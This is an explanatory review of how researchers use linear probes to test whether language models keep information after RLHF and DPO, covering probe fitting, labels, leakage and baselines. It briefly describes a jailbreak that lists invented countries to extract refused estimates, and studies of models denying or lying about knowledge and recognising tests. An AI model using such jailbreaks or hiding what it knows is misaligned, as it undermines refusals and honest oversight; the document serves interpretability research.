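# Linear probes as a test of what language models retain after RLHF

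## What the test asks: post-training, hidden states and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Researchers use probes, among other things, to study how a language model changes when its developers train it on human judgements of its answers, most famously by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After such training, a model may refuse, hedge or stay neutral where it would once have answered directly. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether the training removed the information or only stopped the model from stating it, so they use a probe to look for the information in the activations.

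Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three small chat models for figures such as the average IQ of a country's population. The models refused about 63% of all the questions. The researchers then got answers with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. One version listed five invented countries with made-up figures and put the real question at the end. Separately, they gave each model only the sentence "This document describes [country]", which does not mention intelligence, and recorded the model's activations at the last word. They fitted a linear regression from those activations to the model's own jailbroken answers, because many of these questions have no reliable true figure. On countries held out of the fitting, the regression's predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at above 0.8.

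So a regression can still predict the number from the activations of a model that usually declines to give it. How much we can conclude from this depends on where the activations come from, what the training changed, and what a regression can find.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector $\mathbf{r}_i^0$ of $d$ numbers for the token at each position $i$. The vector then passes through $L$ layers, each of which adds to it twice:

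$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{r}_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathbf{r}_1^{l-1},\dots,\mathbf{r}_i^{l-1}), \qquad \mathbf{r}_i^{l} = \mathbf{u}_i + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathbf{u}_i)$$

The attention step, which produces the intermediate vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. (The equations omit some rescaling.) In "The capital of France is", the starting vector for "is" contains no information about France, so attention has to bring it in from the earlier token before the model can give "Paris" a high probability.

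The vector $\mathbf{r}_i^l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so a ten-token prompt produces 320 of them. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix $\mathbf{U}$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3), and turns the scores into probabilities:

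$$P(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i) = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{r}_i^L)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the final hidden state feeds directly into these probabilities. Information in an earlier hidden state affects the text only if later computation carries it forward, so a model can hold information that never appears in its output.

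### What post-training optimises

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights so that the model gives high probability to the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Post-training is all training after that, and it produces the tuned model.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pre-training objective but uses different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give each response token a higher probability, given the tokens before it.

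RLHF adds a judgement of quality. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the three-step recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally the team tuned the language model against the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective of that last step as

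$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ the reward. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes output probabilities that drift from those of a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model.

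Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without reinforcement learning. The best possible model for a given reward has a known form: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues assume, as RLHF usually does, that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term then cancels, and what remains is an ordinary classification loss on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function:

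$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of response $y$'s probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

These post-training objectives score only output probabilities and contain no term for hidden states. If a model stops stating an estimate, training may have erased the estimate, or later layers may no longer turn it into words. The loss can be the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure which one happened.

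Many papers described as studies of RLHF test models that never went through reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 is the standard example. Meta did train a reward model on human preferences, but used it for rejection sampling, in which the language model generated typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and the best-scoring one became fine-tuning data. Meta then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, over six rounds. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and worked better. In *The Neutral Mask*, a study of political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B, Tam (2026) states that the model's post-training used no reinforcement learning and warns that a PPO pipeline might behave differently.

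Some evidence suggests that the method matters. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference methods to the same three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and probed for the difference between preferred and rejected responses. PPO left that difference about as easy to read as before. DPO made it harder to read in two of the three model families, while GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, made it easier. The models had already been instruction-tuned, and the probes tested for response quality, not for information the models withheld. The results are a reason not to assume that a DPO finding also holds for PPO, but they don't predict how either method would affect a probe's ability to read an estimate that a model refuses to give.

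*WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual post-training sequence as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The last stage now often rewards checkable outcomes, such as a correct final answer, instead of human ratings. Comparing a base model with its released tuned version measures the combined effect of all these stages, and the preference stage may not be the one that changes the model most. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) followed one model through its released stages and measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt made it abandon a correct answer. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two stages, though this result comes from a single training lineage.

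### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the model, saves the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer and token position, and fits a linear function from hidden states to labels. The model's own weights stay as they are. For a yes-or-no label $z$ the usual choice is logistic regression,

$$P(z=1\mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)$$

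with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ chosen to minimise cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label. For several categories, softmax replaces $\sigma$ and a matrix replaces $\mathbf{w}$. For a numerical label such as an IQ estimate the choice is ridge regression. Given $n$ hidden states $\mathbf{h}_j$ with labels $z_j$, it picks the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty:

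$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(z_j - \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights. This matters here because Shrivastava and Holtzman had 222 countries and hidden states with thousands of components. With so many more components than examples, an unpenalised regression can generally fit any set of training labels perfectly.

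The weights $\mathbf{w}$ also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Tam fitted a logistic probe to hidden states from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.935, which is the probability that it scores a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one (chance is 0.5). Projecting another text's hidden state onto the same direction gives a partisan score for that text.

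Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers that feed it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract. Probe scores are still best read as a measure of this ease of extraction, which training can reduce without destroying the information.

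The idea was slightly older in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022, traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The method had drawn serious criticism by the time of the review. Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows that the hidden states correlate with a property but does not show whether the model uses that property.

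The main reason to keep the probe linear, even though a neural network would often score higher, is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang tested this in 2019 by giving probes random labels that only memorisation could reproduce. Belinkov reports that linear probes did much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while nonlinear probes tended to do well on both. A linear probe is also easy to fit, since its loss has no misleading local minima. Pimentel and colleagues, however, argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Their argument is fair if the aim is to measure everything a hidden state contains, but less persuasive if the aim is to find what the rest of the model could readily extract.

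*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an architectural argument for using linear probes. Attention copies information between positions through linear maps, and the unembedding matrix is also linear, so any feature that the model reads in these ways must lie in a fixed linear subspace. The theorem covers only features with a linear readout, and the MLP layers are not linear. The paper also shows that a failed linear probe does not prove that the information has gone. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear layer got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%.

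### What post-training can do to a piece of information

These studies use two kinds of labels. An attribute is a property of something the text is about, such as a country's average IQ or a tweet's political leaning. A state is a condition that holds while the model processes a particular input, such as whether the question it was given is answerable.

A second distinction is between encoding information and decision information. Encoding information is whatever someone can recover from hidden states, whether or not the model uses it, while decision information changes the output when someone alters it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a base model can encode which software tool a request needs while rarely generating the tool's name. When Tam added a direction associated with anti-Biden rhetoric to the base model's hidden states, the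 model's text about federal diversity programmes turned to ridicule, so that direction carried decision information in the base model.

With these terms, post-training could have any of the following effects on information that the base model had:

- Erased. Nothing recoverable remains, by a linear probe or any other.
- Weakened. The information is still there, but fainter or noisier, and probes make more errors.
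- Moved to another direction. A probe trained afresh on the tuned model works, but the base model's probe, applied unchanged, does not.
- Kept but disconnected from the output. This is Tam's account of political leaning: the same anti-Biden direction, added to the tuned model, left its text neutral. The disconnection was not total, because in earlier experiments that Tam describes, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did change what it wrote.
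- Kept and still used. Shrivastava and Holtzman favour this reading for some refused estimates, because their probes' predictions agreed with the models' choices when a jailbreak made them compare two occupations. Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than an intervention, since both could follow from some third thing, such as how prestigious the occupation is.

Tuning can change both the strength and the orientation of a direction in the hidden states, and the strength can increase. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tuning made a direction linked to misleading cues three to five times stronger and also rotated it.

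A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these cases. Tam's AUC of 0.935 comes from the tuned model alone, so the information could be unchanged, could have moved, or could no longer influence the text. Post-training could also have created a distinction that the base model lacked. A low figure is ambiguous too, because the information could have been erased, weakened or put into a form that no linear function can read. Researchers need the base model and its probe to tell whether the information moved. They also have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly to tell whether the model still uses the information.

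## Choosing the labels and prompts, and showing that the model suppresses the information

A probe can't show that a model retains suppressed information unless the model is suppressing it. Suppose a tuned model declines to estimate a country's average IQ. Post-training may have taught it to decline, but the base model might have declined too, or given a different number each time. So researchers should first put the same questions to both models, sample several answers from each, and count how often each model expresses the information.

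Base models also refuse some harmful requests, though generally less often than their tuned versions, so the change in refusal rate is what matters. The two models may also need different formatting. Some base models respond to a chat template by repeating the instruction or writing nonsense, which lowers their count for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Researchers then have to adjust the template while keeping the wording of the question fixed.

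### Refusing, denying, staying neutral and not volunteering

A model may refuse by openly declining to answer, deny by stating something false or claiming to lack information it has, or stay neutral by describing several views without committing to any. It may also just not volunteer the information. For example, it might summarise a politician's speech without mentioning the party, yet name the party when asked. Leaving the information out counts as suppression only if the model also fails to give it when asked directly.

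Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, scored several of these cases separately. They asked two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba 90 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. They built a reference list of over 1,500 facts by sampling 20 answers per question from an uncensored model, keeping facts that appeared at least three times, and having another model verify them. A judge model first decided whether each Qwen3 response was a refusal and, if not, marked every reference fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. A contradicted fact suggests denial, while an unmentioned one may only mean the answer was short.

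Neutral answers need their own labeling rule because they contain nothing false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, used a judge model that was told to treat phrases like "some people say" as giving no clear answer. It counted evasion separately from lying and excluded omissions. The automated pipeline agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, so a small difference between two models' rates could come from the judge.

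### Ruling out ignorance

A model can only suppress information that it has. Casademunt and colleagues' evidence that Qwen3 has the information is that it sometimes correctly answers questions that it answers falsely at other times. They favoured questions with this mixture of true and false answers over questions that Qwen3 always refused. This strengthens the evidence that Qwen3 knows the answers, but it also means that their rates don't estimate how often Qwen3 censors in general.

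Ren and colleagues measured what a model believes separately from what it states under pressure. One prompt gave the model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Other prompts asked about the same fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the model lacked the knowledge or answered inconsistently, they recorded "no belief" and did not count a lie. This method works when the pressure comes from the prompt, but post-training can make a model refuse the neutral questions too. In that case, the base model's answers are the best evidence that the model ever had the information.

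Failure to produce an answer does not prove ignorance, even over many attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores above a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{\tilde a\in W}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$A$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong answers, and $S$ is any scoring function. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was correct. They tested three instruction-tuned models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average,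 from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

The result also makes it harder to argue for suppression. Nobody trains models to hide who published a record, so the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers probably comes from ordinary limits on how models generate text. A probe that beats a model's answers is therefore not enough to show that post-training suppressed anything. Researchers also need to measure how the gap changes from the base model to the tuned one, or compare it with the gap on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

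A model can refuse a request because it doesn't know the answer or because its policy is not to give it. To separate these two causes, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. The prompts in each set share a topic and format, such as a request for someone's phone number. One prompt names a target that does not exist, so the model cannot know the answer. Another names a real and sensitive target, so the model should not answer. The other two are controls, which minimally edit the first two to make the request answerable or harmless. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls.

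A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also distinguished knowledge refusals from theirs, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals reached only 58 to 63%. A probe that seems to detect information the model won't give may therefore partly detect an upcoming refusal of any kind. Including unanswerable questions in the dataset can reveal this.

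### Three sources of labels

A probe needs a target value for each example, and the choice of target determines what a high score means. If the probe predicts a country's life expectancy, the target could be the published figure, the base model's answer or the tuned model's answer.

Gekhman and colleagues used labels from outside the model, which test whether hidden states predict the facts. These labels have the advantage that they don't require any model to answer questions. But a probe trained on true values can succeed by combining other information. For example, if a hidden state encodes a country's region and income, a regression could estimate life expectancy fairly well from it, even if the model never forms its own estimate. And where the model has the fact wrong, a probe that reads the model's estimate perfectly will appear to make an error.

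Of the possible labels, the base model's answers come closest to measuring what survived post-training. A probe trained on them tests whether the tuned model's hidden states still predict those answers, and the test can include items that the tuned model always refuses. A low score is ambiguous, however, because post-training may have replaced the base model's estimate with a different one instead of erasing it.

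Using the tuned model's own answers as labels, when it gives them, tests what the model would say now. These labels are subject to selection bias, because the items a model refuses most firmly are the most likely to be missing. Shrivastava and Holtzman, for example, dropped every item for which their jailbreak failed. The jailbreak may also affect the answers.

When more than one kind of label exists, it helps to train a separate probe on each. If hidden states predict the model's mistaken answers better than the true values, the probe is probably reading something close to the model's own estimate.

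### Token position, pooling and layer

A prompt of $N$ tokens produces $N$ hidden states at each layer, and a probe usually needs one vector. Taking the last token's hidden state is common, because attention can bring information there from the whole prompt. Pooling combines several positions instead. Mean pooling averages them, which for a linear probe is the same as scoring each token and averaging the scores:

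$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i + b\big) = \mathbf{w}^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{h}_i\Big) + b$$

Averaging activations across tokens dilutes a signal that appears at only a few of them. Max pooling takes the largest value of each component across tokens, which preserves the signal but is sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared these options, along with using only the last token, for detecting environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

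Attention pooling, one of the options in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), learns which tokens to weight. A trained query vector $\mathbf{q}$ scores each token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{h}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{h}_j)}$$

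The probe as a whole is nonlinear because the weights depend on the hidden states, even though the classifier on top is linear. It can fit more than a plain linear probe, so it needs stricter baselines.

The token position can also change which property a probe reads. According to *HARC* (2026), earlier work found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after the instruction. A researcher who probes only the final token of the prompt could mistake a representation of refusal for one of harmfulness.

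The choice of layer is less stable than published results tend to suggest. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a popular measure of whether models recognise that they are being tested. The measure uses the difference between mean hidden states on test-like and ordinary prompts, and its score is how well that direction separates other prompts at the best layer. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in the worst case across 83%, because many layers scored almost equally well. Reporting the score at every layer avoids overinterpreting one peak.

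Noël wrote 12 versions of the measurement that all fitted the published description but differed in small processing details, such as the layers searched, the treatment of blank tokens and the newline convention. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single component and over ten times the share due to differences between models.

The wording of the prompts had a similarly large effect. Noël crossed six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of one model family, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Adding more test items would not have fixed this, because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël calculates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings,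 assuming the models differ as much as earlier studies implied. One wording is clearly too few, but the exact number is uncertain because the estimates rest mainly on four models.

### Input leakage

If a prompt contains the label, or something that reliably accompanies it, a probe can score well by using information from the prompt. The hidden state at any position encodes a good deal about the preceding words, so a high score then shows only that the model processed its input. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the prompt text alone.

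A probe meant to detect test recognition can respond almost entirely to the prompt's format. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual user requests, so the label coincides with the format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test items in conversational form.

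Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. Its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it recognised every conversational test item. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two original groups, whose medians had been 248 and 113 characters, and removed answers that the rewriting model had added to the prompts. Removing those answers raised the standard probe's error on the multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had made that probe look more accurate than it was. Devbunova trained and tested the improved probe on the same four datasets, so it may recognise the datasets rather than the purpose, which only a test on a fifth dataset could rule out.

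### The White Bear study

Leakage is the main difficulty with *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026). Ramnauth and Scassellati tested whether a concept remains in a language model's hidden states when the prompt forbids the model to mention it. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought hard to avoid. The suppression comes from an instruction and the model's weights stay the same, so the study cannot show what RLHF or any other training does to information.

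They chose 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm and religion, and wrote 136 contextual prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each appeared in five conditions, giving 680 prompts:

- nothing added (absent);
- "Include white bear in the description" (mention);
- "Do not mention white bear" (direct suppression);
- an instruction not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions (indirect suppression);
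- "Do not mention flowers" (unrelated suppression).

For each concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a logistic probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Positive examples were sentences about the concept, and negative examples were matched sentences without it. Some negatives were deliberately close to the concept, such as "A large animal moved through the snow." The probes reached a mean AUC of 0.86 on held-out examples when they used last-token hidden states. Ramnauth and Scassellati then applied the probes to the five conditions. The table gives the average probe score, from 0 to 1, at the layer where the score under direct suppression most exceeded the score in the absent condition.

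| Hidden states used | Mean AUC | Layer | Absent | Mention | Direct suppression | Indirect suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.860 | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.919 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Concept's own tokens | 0.880 | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

With the last token, the effect of suppression peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the instruction briefly makes the concept more accessible, and that later layers then weaken it as the model moves towards a compliant answer. With mean pooling, the score stayed high through nearly the whole network, close to the score for prompts that asked for the concept.

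In the last-token result at layer 3, prompts that asked for a white bear scored slightly below prompts that never mentioned one. Word order is probably the reason. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" does not, and early layers may have carried little information from the concept to the last token. If so, the early peak reflects sentence structure more than suppression. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite bias from instruction endings as a reason for preferring mean pooling.

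Mean pooling has its own leakage problem, which is clearest at layer 0. The vectors there represent individual tokens before any attention, so a linear probe on their average only adds up a fixed score for each token. Pooling only the concept's own tokens gave a layer 0 score of 0.802 for both direct suppression and mention, because the probe was detecting the words "white bear".

The indirect condition is meant to deal with this, and it does remove the name. Its scores remained well above those of the absent condition under every kind of pooling. But the description still contains "white" and "arctic", and in the replication on Mistral-7B the indirect effect was largest at layer 0, where only individual words can contribute. In the same analysis, the effect peaked at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at layer 28, the last layer, in Gemma-7B-IT, so individual words may not explain the whole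 effect there. Even so, inferring from the prompt that a large white arctic mammal is a bear is different from retaining something the prompt does not supply.

The unrelated instruction would show whether "do not mention" has an effect by itself, but Ramnauth and Scassellati report its results only for attention and outputs, not for the probes. Text written under direct suppression was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from the absent condition (a paired difference of 0.012), which they interpret as the concept leaking through. Text written under unrelated suppression was closer still, by about the same amount, which counts against that interpretation. They also report that no suppressed output named the concept, but their method excluded outputs that did, and 375 of 408 remained in the direct condition.

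The study therefore gives good evidence that a concept can still be read from the hidden states when the prompt tells the model not to mention it. This is unsurprising, because the model has to read the instruction. The study's controls don't establish whether the probe detects a persistent concept or just the words in the prompt.

Shrivastava and Holtzman's neutral prompt avoids most of this problem because it names only the country. A probe that predicts an IQ estimate from this prompt must use something that the model associates with the country. Prediction usually improved when they used hidden states from the jailbreak prompts instead, but they note that the model might be making up an answer in response to the jailbreak, so the neutral prompt is the stricter test. A neutral prompt can still leak some information. For example, the spelling of a person's name can indicate gender or ethnicity.

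### A checklist for the dataset

- Ask the base and tuned models the same questions several times, and score refusal, denial, neutrality and omission separately.
- Include matched questions that the model cannot answer, and harmless ones of similar difficulty.
- State where the labels come from and how many items had no usable answer.
- Take hidden states from prompts that name the entity but not the attribute, its synonyms or a description of it.
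- Match length, format and source across the labels, or include every combination.
- Use about ten wordings and report the score for each.
- Fix the token position, pooling and layer rule before looking at the test results.
- Run the probe at layer 0 too, where a high score means that the words alone are enough.

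## Fitting the probe and setting accuracy baselines

After fitting a probe to hidden states and labels, a researcher has to compare its accuracy with what a classifier could reach without the model's hidden states. In an invented example, a tuned model declines to judge which of two parties a political speech comes from. The researcher fits a probe for party on 1,000 speeches, uses 200 more to choose the layer, and tests it on a final 200. Each test speech is by a different politician, none of whom appears in the other two sets. One party gave 60% of the test speeches, so always guessing that party has an accuracy of 0.60. A classifier that uses only the words of the speech reaches 0.82, and the probe reaches 0.86.

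### Why training accuracy means nothing

Without regularisation, the probe could classify all 1,000 training speeches correctly, and it could do the same if the researcher had assigned the parties by tossing a coin. To see why, append a 1 to each hidden state (this handles the offset) and stack the $n$ results as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d+1$ columns. Code the labels as +1 and −1 in a vector $\mathbf{z}$. If $n \le d+1$ and the rows are linearly independent, the equation

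$$X\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{z}$$

has a solution for every possible $\mathbf{z}$, and the weights that solve it put every training item on the correct side of the boundary. Points that meet this condition are in general position. Llama 3.1 8B has $d = 4{,}096$, so a linear probe can perfectly separate any labelling of up to 4,097 such points.

Perfect separation stays likely well beyond that number. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a random labelling of $n$ points in general position is separable with probability

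$$P(n,d) = 2^{\,1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This equals 1 up to $n = d+1$ and falls to one half at $n = 2(d+1)$, which is 8,194 for Llama 3.1 8B. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) similarly shows that when randomly labeled points arrive one at a time, the expected number that remain separable is twice the dimension. Most probing datasets are smaller than this, so only accuracy on held-out items is informative.

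### Standardising and regularising

The components of a hidden state can differ greatly in scale. Standardising subtracts each component's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde h_k = \frac{h_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Standardising the components matters because the fit penalises large weights. A component that varies 100 times as much as another needs only a hundredth of the weight to have the same effect, which incurs a ten-thousandth of the penalty, so the probe will favour it even if it is no more informative. The researcher computes each component's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ from the training items alone, then uses the same values to standardise the validation and test items.

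Researchers regularise a logistic probe by adding the ridge penalty, $\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, to the cross-entropy. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights, so the probe follows individual training items less closely. Researchers can choose $\lambda$ on validation data or by cross-validation within the training set, which means fitting on some parts (folds) of the data and scoring on the rest. Some fix it in advance. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for what a user's request would require of an AI agent, such as looking something up or making a booking. They standardised with training statistics only and used one fixed penalty throughout.

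Another way to limit overfitting is to reduce the number of components before fitting the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so it kept only the 16 directions along which the hidden states varied most, using the training fold alone to find them. This also discards any property that varies along a minor direction, which could make retained information look erased.

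Mistakes can occur before fitting begins. Some software adds a start-of-text marker when it applies a chat template and another when it tokenizes the text. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored at chance (AUC 0.534) with the duplicated marker. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the AUC.

### Keeping entities and templates apart

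If speeches by the same politician appear in both the training and test sets, the probe could link that politician's favourite subject or district name to the party and score well without any general representation of party. The same problem can arise with prompts built from one template, translations of one question, or edited versions of one text. The researcher should keep each group of related items on one side of the split.

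*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how much the choice of split can matter when detecting a model's false answers. Its dataset has several questions about each scientist it covers. For Llama, one detection method had an AUC of 0.908 with the data split by person and 0.917 with a random split. A second method, a small neural network, went from 0.765 to 0.904, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.143 to 0.013. Mistral and Qwen showed the same pattern. Part of the change may come from using a single test set for the random split but cross-validation for the split by person.

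Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical items with opposite labels. A random split often put one item of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gave the test item the training item's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with the random split and 0.56 with a split that kept each pair together.

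Median accuracy can stay high even when one category's result depends entirely on leakage between the training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the vocabulary vectors of Pythia-160M, a small open model, for categories of words. In a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered median balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, only from 0.874 to 0.841. But one category dropped to exactly 0.500, which is chance, so all of its above-chance accuracy had come from the shared words.

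Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect corrupted reasoning, and AUC differed by no more than 0.003 between grouped and ungrouped splits for all five models. But researchers can't know this in advance, and a grouped split takes little extra work.

To keep the topic from predicting the label, Choo and colleagues wrote 210 families of requests. Each family had one request for each of the eight classes, all set in the same scenario. They kept each family on one side of the train-test split and reserved five of the 25 subject areas for testing.

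### Choosing the layer

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researcher fits 32 probes, one per layer, and usually wants to report only one. Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, because part of that layer's lead is due to chance on those particular test items.

Suppose the hidden states carry nothing about the label and the test set has 100 items, 50 of each class. Each probe's accuracy then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}=0.05$. If the 32 results were independent, the largest would lie about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average:

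$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best accuracy}] \approx 0.50 + 2.07\times 0.05 \approx 0.60$$

A researcher who reported only the best layer would therefore expect 60% accuracy on pure noise. Real layers are correlated, because each adds to the hidden state from the one before, so choosing the best layer raises accuracy by less than this.

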